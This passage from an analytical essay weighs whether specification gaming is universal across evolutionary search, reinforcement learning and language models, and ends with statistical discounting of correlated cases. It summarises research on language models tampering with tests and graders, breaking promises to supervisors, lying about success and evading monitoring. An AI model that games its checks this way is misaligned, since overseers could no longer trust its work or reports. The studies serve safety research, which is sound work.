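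### The habit of rewarding what is easy to measure

Designers in all three fields tend to choose a proxy that is easy to measure, often one that is already available. A simulator tracks each object's position and speed, a game displays a score, and a software project usually comes with tests.

Sims measured a creature's average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. A rigid tower of height h has its centre of mass about halfway up. When the tower topples, the centre of mass lands about h/2 to one side, so its average speed over T seconds is roughly

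$$\bar v \approx \frac{h}{2T}$$

A tower 20 metres tall would score one metre per second by falling over, and a taller one would score more. Any designer who rewards speed and lets the body grow makes this exploit possible. Greater length isn't always a cheat, because longer legs help with walking up to a point, and help with falling only when they are well beyond it. Ha's walkers generally developed longer, thinner legs for the obstacle course, even with limits on their dimensions.

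Two other entries on Krakovna's list match each other more closely than Sims's creatures and Ha's walkers do. In 2008 Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump. He first rewarded the height of the centre of gravity, and some creatures grew into towers. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times higher than before. In 2017 Popov and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to teach a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for raising the red brick's underside above a certain height, and it learned to flip the brick over instead of stacking it.

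One designer wanted jumping and the other wanted stacking, but both rewarded the height of the part that started at the bottom, and both got an upside-down result. This supports half of the universality hypothesis, since two very different optimizers exploited the same kind of flaw. It is equally good evidence that designers share habits, because two people with unrelated aims wrote almost the same objective.

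Another recurring mistake is to reward progress without charging for its loss. Samvelyan and colleagues built a StarCraft II benchmark in which a team of learning agents fights an enemy army, and rewarded the agents for damage to the enemy's health or shields. Soldiers of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields. The agents learned to wound them, let them recover and wound them again. If an enemy starts with health H and shields S, and regrows G points of shield during the fight, the damage rewards for killing it come to

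$$H+S+G$$

H and S are fixed, so the agents can earn more only by making the fight last longer. Subtracting a point of reward for every point that regrew would bring the total back to H + S, however long the fight lasted.

Researchers had known for decades that an agent can get stuck in a loop, collecting reward again and again without making progress. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for getting closer to a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. The next year Andrew Ng and colleagues described a football robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it. They showed that designers can prevent this by rewarding changes in a measure of progress, so that losing ground subtracts as much reward as gaining it added. The CoastRunners boat of 2016 and the StarCraft agents of 2019 exploited the same kind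 of loop long after this remedy was published, so designers' habits explain a good deal of the gaming in these cases.

Programming tasks connect evolution with language models in a similar way. GenProg usually measured a program's fitness by the number of tests it passed. When researchers used it to repair a sorting program, their tests checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. About a decade later, Google DeepMind built FunSearch, in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch once found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. As in the case where GenProg deleted files, the designers had left the answer where a candidate program could reach it.

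The table sets out the main overlaps. The three compilers link every pair of fields, so it leaves them out.

| Pair of fields | Experimenters | Test environments | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and reinforcement learning | Ha worked in both | Atari games; simulators that handle contact badly | Speed, height, game score |
| Reinforcement learning and language models | OpenAI, including Christiano; Samvelyan | NetHack, with a reward based on a language model | Human approval, or a model trained to predict it |
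| Evolution and language models | Clune, who worked on evolved robots and the automated research system | Test programs that a candidate can tamper with | Tests passed; match with a stored answer |

Evolution and reinforcement learning overlap mostly in their tasks and measures. The best-known pairs of matching exploits come from tasks they share, in which simulated bodies are rewarded for moving. Reinforcement learning and language model research have the most people in common, and their training methods are also linked.

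### Older cases, and objectives from outside AI

A defender of the universality hypothesis can reply that much of this record is older than the AI safety community and its catalogues. Sims's creatures date from 1994. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed to zero, which counted as a very gentle landing. Feldt drew conclusions about testing software, not about dangerous AI. The bicycle and the football robot show that reinforcement learning had such cases in the 1990s too. Even earlier, in the early 1980s, a program called Eurisko earned points by listing itself as the author of valuable items.

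The reply is right that worry about AI safety did not produce these cases, but it does less to rule out other shared causes. Sims and Feldt both relied on home-made physics simulations and a simple numerical score, as many later researchers did. Their cases also reached Krakovna's list through the 2018 collection, and the bicycle and football robot cases reached it through Branwen, so the same few people collected both the old cases known today and the new ones.

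Objectives that people outside AI wrote for their own purposes provide better evidence against designers' habits as the explanation for gaming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes at least two. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their own well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected the model, the search broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Marc Schoenauer used a standard criterion from geophysics to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. The evolved layouts scored very well, but an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could take them for a solution.

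Neither objective came from a habit that AI researchers pick up from one another. People in every field may still leave out what they take for granted, as the physicists did when they failed to rule out atoms in the same place. But that explanation hardly competes with the universality hypothesis, which already assumes that proxies are imperfect. These are only two cases, and both involve evolutionary search and come from the same collection. A reinforcement-learning agent or a language model that gamed the same carbon model would be more informative than another walking robot that fell over.

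## How separate the language-model cases are from the earlier ones

Language models provide evidence for the universality hypothesis that is only partly separate from the evidence from evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. They differ from the earlier systems in that they learn mostly from text, they write software and answer customers instead of walking or racing, and they game often enough for researchers to measure rates. But they have at least three links to the older cases. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, so much of their gaming may be the same process in a new kind of system. Their training text includes accounts of earlier gaming, which they could be imitating. And some evolutionary systems now use a language model to write their candidate programs, so one exploit can count as both an evolutionary case and a language-model case.

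### How often language models game

Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, Robert McCarthy and David Lindner built eight settings for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, each with a way to score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer-service model can give customers a link to rate it, and withholding the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones counts as gaming. In another, a file that should describe a task is empty, and the model can pass a loose automatic check by making up an answer. Every leading model they tested gamed at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate and two Claude models the lowest.

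Rates from other tests vary widely. Among the 2026 figures Rogero collects, the evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of one set of programming tasks in about 80 percent of its attempts. In its audit, Cursor judged that 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieving a known solution. The research group Transluce flagged nearly 2 percent of transcripts of real coding sessions as severe cases of lying about success or evading monitoring. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models game more.

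How often language models exploit loopholes depends heavily on the environment. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that removing opportunities for exploits from the test environment cut exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. Unlike the anecdotes, these rates also count the runs without exploits, but most of them come from tests in which someone had left a loophole, so they don't give a general rate for language models.

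### The same process in a new kind of system

A common algorithm for training language models on mathematics and code is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to one problem, a grader scores them, and each answer receives an "advantage":

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}$$

Here Rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and R̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem it can't solve. One tampers with the test and gets a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The tampering answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to tamper. Ha's algorithm used its batches of walkers in much the same way.

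Nishimura-Gasparian and his colleagues tested four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The rate of gaming roughly quadrupled in the coding settings, which resemble the tasks used in training, and rose by 43 percent in the others.

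The same figures show that gaming did not begin with this training. An increase of 32 percent means the earlier model already gamed at 76 percent of the later rate, and an increase of 170 percent means it gamed at 37 percent. But the earlier models may already have been through reinforcement learning on human ratings, as chat models commonly have, so their gaming is not good evidence of a separate origin. In the pair with the smallest increase, the earlier model had also learned from the written answers of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which are the later models in two of the other pairs. Some of the increase may also reflect skill, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them.

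*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) seems at first to show gaming without any training on the task. For the study, Çağatan and Zhao made a text version of AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid-shaped tasks that Krakovna helped design for reinforcement-learning agents. Several tasks have both a visible reward and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. In the Absent Supervisor task, a short route to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to avoid the tile either way. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points of visible reward and 13 of hidden reward. In Boat Race, a small version of the CoastRunners problem, the model stepped on and off a single arrow tile instead of going round the track.

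These results are weaker evidence of an independent origin than they look. GPT-5-mini and the other three models in this part of the study had probably already been trained with reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. The prompts also left out the tasks' goals and rewards, so that the models would not recognise the tasks from their training text, but a model that is never told about a reward can hardly be pursuing it. All four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, as they would if they were just heading for the goal. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini's hidden score was higher than its visible one.

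Çağatan and Zhao then trained four sizes of an older model, Qwen2.5, on some of the tasks with GRPO. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter version scored about −24 on visible and −23 on hidden reward in Boat Race. Afterwards it scored about 22 on visible and close to 0 on hidden reward, because it had learned to step back and forth on one tile. Rewarding individual steps, prompting the model to explore and giving it a longer memory of its moves did not remove the failures in the tasks where the researchers tried them.

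They conclude that reinforcement learning produced the gap between the two scores. This seems right, although the untrained model was so bad at the task that it had little chance to game it. The loop did not yield more visible reward than racing. A larger model that completed laps earned about 24 points, so the visible reward barely differed between the two strategies, and training settled on the one that the model happened to find first.

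Other researchers have designed experiments around the same question. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses models from late 2024, the last generation before reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers became standard, so that any gaming has to start in the experiment. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a model that has had only supervised training on the task. It then checks the model's answers against a more trustworthy measure than the proxy reward. Gaming was more common among answers whose proxy reward went up than among answers overall.

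Reinforcement learning is therefore a strong link between the language models and the game-playing agents, and most of the language-model cases extend the older record to new tasks. This has some value, because nobody could have learned from CoastRunners that the same process would affect customer service. Rogero points out that gaming doesn't require reinforcement learning, citing a network that learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken them. But that network was not a language model, and it still used deep learning.

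### Models that act on what the grader rewards

Language models may also game in a way that Sims's creatures could not. A creature that fell over had no representation of the fitness function, and selection kept it. A language model has information about how graders work and can use that information to choose an answer.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, a tendency the paper calls reward-seeking. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership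 that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse.

Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. The measure of interest is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{breaks promise}\mid\text{grader rewards completion})-P(\text{breaks promise}\mid\text{grader rewards honesty})$$

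A version from early in the run broke its promise at rates of 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16 points. A late version did so at rates of 87 and 9 percent, a gap of 78 points. The late version's rate was already close to 87 percent before it saw any of the documents, so the documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty changed its behavior most.

The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless coding-style choices, using four versions of o3 and 14 sets of tasks. When the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law, the later versions followed the grader more, though the increase was clearer on some tasks than others. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap between them changed much less. So a general improvement in absorbing documents does not fully explain the shift toward the grader.

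This is good evidence that reinforcement learning contributed something of its own. The documents described what the grader rewards, not how AI models behave, so the copies could not have been imitating a model described in them. Ordinary training text also explains the widening gap poorly, since it would have to affect later versions much more than earlier ones from the same run. That text may still have supplied the concept of a grader, which reinforcement learning then made more useful.

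The evidence comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Reward-seeking also differs from gaming, because a model that follows its grader behaves well whenever the grader rewards the right thing. But the two seem connected. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that another group had trained on coding tasks until it cheated on the tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a similar test of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

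The o3 results therefore strengthen the link to reinforcement learning but weaken the comparison with evolution. When an optimizer's candidates have no information about the grader, selection can still produce gaming, as it did with the falling creatures, but not the kind seen in o3, which requires that information.

### What models may have learned from text

Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested whether models reward hack more after training on documents that discuss the behaviour without demonstrating it. They gave partly trained models one of two sets of invented documents, one saying that Anthropic's model Claude always reward hacks when it can and the other saying that it never does. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking on office-style tasks rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent with the first set and fell to 3.5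 percent with the second. One of the other models showed no increase with the first set.

The models were trained on an extreme amount of this text, roughly 90 to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), concentrated at the end of their initial training. Further training of the kind companies use removed nearly all of the most serious effects and greatly weakened the others.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary conditions in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. Each question offered an aligned and a misaligned action, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned one half the time. A model trained on normal web text chose it 45 percent of the time, and one trained on text with most discussion of AI removed chose it 31 percent of the time. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1 percent of the training data,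 lowered the rate to 9 percent. Text about AI clearly affected the models' answers, but the questions concerned things like deception and avoiding shutdown, and choosing between two described actions is very different from exploiting a flawed test.

The most literal link to the older cases is in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). Jose and Stastny trained a Llama model on about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as acceptable, one of which begins by retelling the CoastRunners boat story. During reinforcement learning on flawed coding problems, the model then learned to game the problems faster and more reliably than the same model without the documents. The documents contained both approval of the hacks and factual information about them, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. Both models' instructions also included hints about the loopholes.

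Even a small effect of text could matter, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. If p is the probability that an answer contains an exploit, the chance that at least one of n answers does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In one of the tests by Hu and colleagues, a program could replace the code that graded it. The model attempted this in 0.02 percent of cases without the extra documents, and in 0.09 percent after training on the set that said Claude always reward hacks. Over 1,000 answers, those rates give an 18 percent and a 59 percent chance of at least one attempt. Over 10,000 answers, the chances are 86 percent and almost 100 percent. Not every attempt would succeed, but the calculation suggests that the documents matter most in short training runs, because a long run would probably come across the exploit without them.

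### Telling imitation from discovery

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test so far. A model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that checks the answer. The proxy is whether the check passes, and the true measure is whether the arithmetic is right. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to game the check and the other six got better at the puzzle.

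The researchers then took models that had not gamed and trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in about 1.2 percent of them. Several of the models began gaming during the reinforcement learning that followed, and one ended up gaming 96 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B's rate stayed close to zero. In a separate experiment with smaller models, raising the share of cheating examples while keeping the total number of examples fixed made gaming start earlier.

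The model that reached 96 percent disabled the check, as o4-mini had sometimes done in the examples. One of the two models that had seen no examples instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. This suggests that the first model copied an exploit and the second found its own. However, the two differed in size, which may also have affected what they did, and the second had still learned from a great deal of text before the experiment.

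A cleaner answer would need comparisons that change only one thing at a time.

| Comparison | If models mainly imitate | If models mainly discover |
|---|---|---|
| The same reinforcement learning on models trained with and without text about gaming | The model without the text games much less | Both game at similar rates in the end |
| A newly invented loophole and a well-known one that is equally easy to use | The model finds the well-known one much sooner | It finds both at about the same speed |
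| Copies of one model shown examples of different exploits | Each copy uses the exploit it was shown | All the copies drift towards whichever exploit is easiest |

Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could attempt the first comparison by training the filtered and unfiltered versions on the same flawed tasks. The filter removed most text about AI, but it was not designed to remove stories about schools that teach to the test or programmers who delete a failing check, and a model could learn the general idea of gaming a rule from those. Removing every such story would probably remove so much text that the two models would differ in other ways too.

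In the older cases, Sims's creatures and the CoastRunners agent didn't learn from text, so they show that an optimizer can find an exploit without a description of one. If language models turned out to be imitating exploits described in their training text, their cases would be weak evidence about optimization, but the older cases would be as good evidence as before.

### Language models inside evolutionary search

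FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that changed a stored answer to make it easier to match, is both a language-model case and an evolutionary one. It gives its best programs back to its language model as material for the next round. The model's weights stay fixed during the search, so the score changes the population of programs but not the model. In this respect, FunSearch is an evolutionary algorithm whose mutations draw on what a language model has learned.

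The language model in FunSearch may have proposed tampering because of its earlier training, or it may have produced many variations, one of which happened to tamper and was kept by selection. Selection can be enough, since GenProg deleted its stored answers without a language model, but that doesn't show which explanation is right for FunSearch.

Researchers could test what causes the tampering by running the same evaluator separately with random edits, edits from a language model that predates the spread of reinforcement learning on code, and edits from a recent model. If tampering appeared equally often with all three, the evaluator and the selection would be the likely cause. If it appeared mainly with the recent model, the exploit would be due more to that model's training. Until someone does this, the FunSearch case can support a claim about evolutionary search or language models, but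 it shouldn't count as a separate case for each.

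## How many independent observations the record contains

Counting FunSearch once instead of twice is easy, but most gaming cases overlap only partly. Two designers who both reward speed still make other choices separately, so the second designer's case adds some evidence, but less than an independent case would. Statisticians handle this by estimating an *effective number of cases*, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the related ones. Anthropologists, biologists and climate scientists have all had to discount related cases, and their experience gives some idea of how large the discount can be.

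### Customs, species and climate models

The anthropologist Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of roughly 350 peoples and, in *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), tried to infer from their recurrence "causes acting over the whole range of mankind". In about 66 of these peoples, husbands or wives had to avoid their spouse's relatives. More than 30 peoples named parents after their children, and 14 of those also required husbands to avoid their wives' relatives. Tylor estimated that chance would have produced only 4 such overlaps.

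Francis Galton, who heard Tylor present the work, objected that two peoples may share a custom because one borrowed it from the other or because both inherited it from a common ancestor. Only customs that arose separately are separate evidence of a general cause. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, and both forms of it apply to gaming cases. Language models may copy exploits from their training text, and researchers reuse simulators, benchmarks and training methods across projects.

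People who compare countries still often overlook the problem. *Neighbours and relatives*, a 2023 paper on cultural evolution, gives the example of Nobel prizes and IKEA stores, which are correlated across countries because both cluster in northern Europe. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) reviewed 100 highly cited articles. Only 42 percent of those on economic development, and 8 percent of those on cultural values, tried to correct for links between countries. The paper also reanalysed 12 published correlations with a fuller correction and found that half were compatible with no association.

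Rough corrections did not help much. In simulated data on countries, with strong geographical clustering and no real relationship, an ordinary analysis found a relationship up to 77 percent of the time. Comparing countries only with others on the same continent still gave a false positive 35 percent of the time, because neighbours within a continent also resemble each other. Sorting gaming cases into evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and language models is a rough correction too, and many of the links between cases run across those groups as well as within them.

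In biology, related species are not fully independent observations. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) considered eight species that form four pairs of close relatives and found that they amount to very nearly four independent points. In another of his examples, 40 species descend from two ancestors, 20 from each, and the number of independent points is closer to 3 than to 40. His remedy was to compare relatives with each other, because the difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split and is therefore independent of the difference between any other such pair. With a known family tree and a model of how traits change, a biologist can get seven independent differences from eight species.

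The gaming record contains a few comparisons of this kind. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four before-and-after pairs of language models. The two models in a pair share their original training text and early design choices, so those can't explain why the later one gamed more. Four differences in the same direction are better evidence about reinforcement learning than four unrelated anecdotes, although the pairs are not fully independent. The closest comparison between optimizers comes from the game Q\*bert, which researchers have given to both evolutionary search and deep reinforcement learning.

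Climate scientists have gone furthest in quantifying the overlap. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) mapped the errors of 24 models in simulating the climate of 1979 to 1999, for 35 quantities such as rainfall and air temperature. Models with similar error maps added little information beyond what the others provided. After subtracting the error pattern common to all the models, Pennell and Reichler estimated that the 24 were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent models. When they left the common pattern in, one of their two methods gave only 3 to 4. A 25th model would have added 1 to 1.5 percent to the total information, compared with about 4 percent if the models had been independent.

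The obvious family connections explained little of this. Several models had a near-twin that came from the same research centre or shared much of its code, but removing six of these raised the effective number by less than 10 percent. Removing the repeat entries from OpenAI or from Samvelyan's projects might therefore leave the remaining gaming cases almost as interdependent as before. The effective number also varied with the quantity examined, from about 3 to about 15. A list of gaming cases could likewise count as many independent observations on whether physics simulators have exploitable bugs, but only one or two on whether optimizers in general game their objectives.

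### The discount formula

The simplest correction needs only the number of cases and how strongly they are correlated. Take n observations, each with variance σ², and let c be the average correlation between pairs of them. The variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)c\bigr)$$

The mean of m independent observations has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

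$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

If the correlation c between observations is 0, each counts in full, and if it is 1, they all count as one. Krakovna's list has about 60 cases, which at a c of 0.5 count as about two independent observations. Three paradigms with the same correlation count as 1.5.

| Average correlation c | Worth of 60 cases | Worth of 3 paradigms | Limit as cases are added |
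|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3 | none |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

The limit in the last column is 1/c. If the correlation is even 0.1, which many people would ignore, any number of cases is worth at most ten independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived similar bounds for correlated sources of information and called them "remarkably low".

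The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, because nobody has measured c for specification gaming. Researchers have measured it for panels of language models that act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

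*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five smaller models, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from three different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.41. Choosing judges from different companies did not make them much more independent, since the correlation between leading models was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within one. Similarly, removing near-duplicate climate models had barely changed the effective number of models.

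A correlation of 0.5 is therefore within the range researchers have found. But language models resemble each other much more than they resemble a 1994 genetic algorithm, so the true correlation across the three paradigms could easily be lower.

### Data that could replace the guess

We can't estimate c from a list of gaming cases, however long, because a correlation measures whether two things vary together, and every entry in the list has the same outcome. Hossain and colleagues could calculate their correlation because they gave every judge the same questions, had trusted answers, and recorded correct judgements as well as mistakes. The equivalent for gaming would be to test several optimizers on the same set of flawed objectives and record every result, including those where the optimizer didn't game the objective.

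Even a full grid would be hard to interpret. If evolutionary search and reinforcement learning gamed the same objectives and no others, their results would be highly correlated. But the universality hypothesis also predicts this correlation if some objectives are more flawed than others, so discounting it would discard evidence for the hypothesis. Galton had the same difficulty with Tylor's data on customs, since peoples can share a custom either because the same general cause acted on each of them or because one borrowed it from another.

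The discount should cover only the resemblance that comes from people, tools and test environments. To isolate it, researchers could have separate teams write objectives for the same task and build separate simulators for it. Write V(shared) for the variance in gaming that depends on the team and simulator, and V(own) for the variance left over among cases with the same team and simulator. Then, for two cases that have both in common,

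$$c=\frac{V_{\text{shared}}}{V_{\text{shared}}+V_{\text{own}}}$$

If optimizers nearly always gamed one team's objectives and hardly ever gamed another's, c would be close to 1, and a dozen cases from one team would provide little more evidence than a single case. The overlaps in personnel would hardly matter if the team made no difference. Hossain and colleagues also warn against relying on the average alone. When they concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall while the majority verdict became less reliable. A few tightly linked clusters of gaming cases could have the same effect, so the grid should include the correlation for each pair of optimizers.

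### Differences within a paradigm and between paradigms

Another thousand runs of a language model would improve the estimate of how often language models game, but would add almost nothing to the estimate of how much that rate differs between paradigms. A forecast about a successor paradigm depends on that difference. Felsenstein's example of 40 species, in two groups of 20, illustrates the problem. Two traits appeared to rise together across the 40 species, but there was no such trend within either group. Because a straight line fits any two points, the difference between the two group averages was enough to produce the entire trend.

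A simple model shows how much the distinction matters. Let the true rate of gaming vary between paradigms with a standard deviation of τ, and let single runs vary around their own paradigm's rate with a standard deviation of σ. If researchers have observed m runs in each of k independent paradigms, the variance of the error in predicting a new paradigm's rate is

$$\tau^2+\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{km}$$

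The first term comes from the new paradigm's departure from the average, the second from having seen only k paradigms, and the third from having seen only km runs. More runs shrink only the third term.

Suppose the average gaming rate across paradigms is 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then τ² is 0.04 and, for a yes-or-no outcome, σ² is about 0.21.

| Evidence | Typical error of the forecast |
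|---|---|
| 60 runs, 20 in each of three paradigms | 23.8 points |
| 6,000 runs, 2,000 in each of three paradigms | 23.1 points |
| 60 runs, 10 in each of six paradigms | 22.4 points |

Collecting a hundred times as many runs reduces the error less than spreading the original 60 over three more paradigms. If the original three paradigms overlap enough to count as only 1.5 independent ones, the error in the top row rises to 26.5 points. No amount of data on other paradigms can bring the error below 20 points, because the new paradigm may differ from them. For a forecast, the useful count is therefore closer to three than to 60, even before discounting for overlap.

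### The next paradigm by Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* converts a record of successes into a probability for the next trial. If s out of n trials have succeeded, and every success rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

A paradigm counts as a success if it has produced at least one clear case of gaming. By Laplace's rule, three successes in three trials give a probability of 4/5, or 0.80, that the next paradigm will also be a success. With 1.5 effective successes in 1.5 effective trials, the probability is 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71, though this is an approximation because the rule is for whole trials. Treating the 60 cases as 60 independent trials would give 61/62, or about 0.98.

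The count of three paradigms is somewhat uncertain, because reinforcement-learning agents and language models now mostly rest on deep learning. For a question about what comes after deep learning, they might count as one paradigm. Two paradigms with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.33 independent observations, which gives an estimate of 0.70, so this choice hardly matters. The starting assumption matters more. The rule gives 0.50 with no evidence. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more initial weight on rates near 0 and 1. It gives 0.88 for three successes and 0.80 for 1.5, so switching to it cancels the whole discount for overlap.

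Whichever version is used, the result is the probability that the next paradigm will produce at least one clear case of gaming, not the share of its systems or their runs that will show gaming.

Laplace's rule also treats the next paradigm as a draw from the same pool as the first three, and there are several reasons to doubt that. The three are in the argument because they are known for gaming, so a paradigm that didn't game would have been left out. People will also choose the next paradigm, probably with gaming in mind, and might prefer designs that avoid it. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found something similar among climate models, where the poorest had dropped out by the next generation. On the other hand, a transformative AI would search far more effectively than the algorithm that bred Sims's creatures, and might find exploits that weaker optimizers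 miss.

*Climate model genealogy* also describes the new generation of climate models as closely tied to its predecessors, sometimes through shared code. A successor to deep learning could likewise inherit today's benchmarks, test suites and habits of writing objectives. If those habits cause gaming, the successor would probably game its objectives even if the universality hypothesis were false. Common causes therefore weaken the case for a law of optimization more than they weaken the forecast. But a forecast that relies on them holds only as long as people keep building AI the same way.

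### What a published case is worth

Laplace's rule doesn't account for how easily a paradigm counts as a success. A single published case of gaming is sufficient, and with enough attempts a case will turn up even if gaming is rare. The formula for the chance that a model tries an exploit at least once in training applies here too. If one run in 1,000 produces gaming, the chance of at least one case in 10,000 independent runs is 99.995 percent.

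| Share of runs that game | Chance of at least one case in 10,000 runs | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 in 2 | practically 100% | 5,000 |

Learning only that a case exists should not help anyone choose between the last two rows, because the likelihood ratio is 1.00005. It does count against the top row, by a factor of about ten. A published case is therefore good evidence that an optimizer can game its objective and that the rate is not tiny, but almost no evidence that the optimizer usually does so.

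The probability of finding at least one case is lower if the runs are correlated. If the 10,000 runs were 100 tasks repeated 100 times each, and every repetition of a task came out the same way, there would be only 100 independent chances. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability would fall to 9.5 percent. So a case from a field that had tried only a handful of tasks would be stronger evidence that gaming is common than a case from a field with decades of varied experiments.

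The number of published cases depends on how often optimizers game their objectives, but also on how many runs took place and what fraction of the gaming runs anyone wrote up. A catalogue of cases doesn't include the total number of runs, so it can't show how frequent gaming is. If researchers publish one in ten gaming runs, for example, 60 published cases imply about 600 gaming runs. Those could have come from 1,200 runs, a rate of 50 percent, or from 600,000 runs, a rate of 0.1 percent.

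Measured rates carry more weight because they include the runs in which nothing happened. Imagine that researchers commit to reporting ten independent runs against a flawed objective, and five of them end in gaming. That result is about 165 times more probable if the true rate is 50 percent than if it is 10 percent:

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^{5}\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{5}\approx 165$$

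If none of the ten had gamed, the result would have favoured the lower rate by a factor of about 357. A collection of anecdotes can never provide such evidence against frequent gaming, because people submit only the runs that went wrong.

Most of the existing rates are for language models, so they mainly show how gaming varies within one paradigm. Comparable rates for evolutionary search, reinforcement-learning agents and language models would be far more useful to a forecaster. If the three gamed the same flawed objectives in 50, 55 and 60 percent of runs, it would be reasonable to expect a rate near 55 percent from a successor of the same general kind. If the rates were 5, 40 and 90 percent, their average of 45 percent would be nearly useless as a prediction. A list of cases could look exactly the same in both situations, because all three paradigms would have gamed.

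## Optimizers from other fields, and results where gaming was weaker or absent

Engineers and investors were optimizing imperfect proxies long before anyone compiled lists of specification gaming. Their failures could be valuable evidence for the universality hypothesis, because these people had different training and software from AI researchers and mostly didn't use neural networks. But some of the failures are ordinary overfitting, so a count of gaming cases should exclude them.

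Suppose a design x has true quality J(x), and its designers score it using n observations:

$$\text{score}_n(x)=J(x)+b(x)+e_n(x)$$

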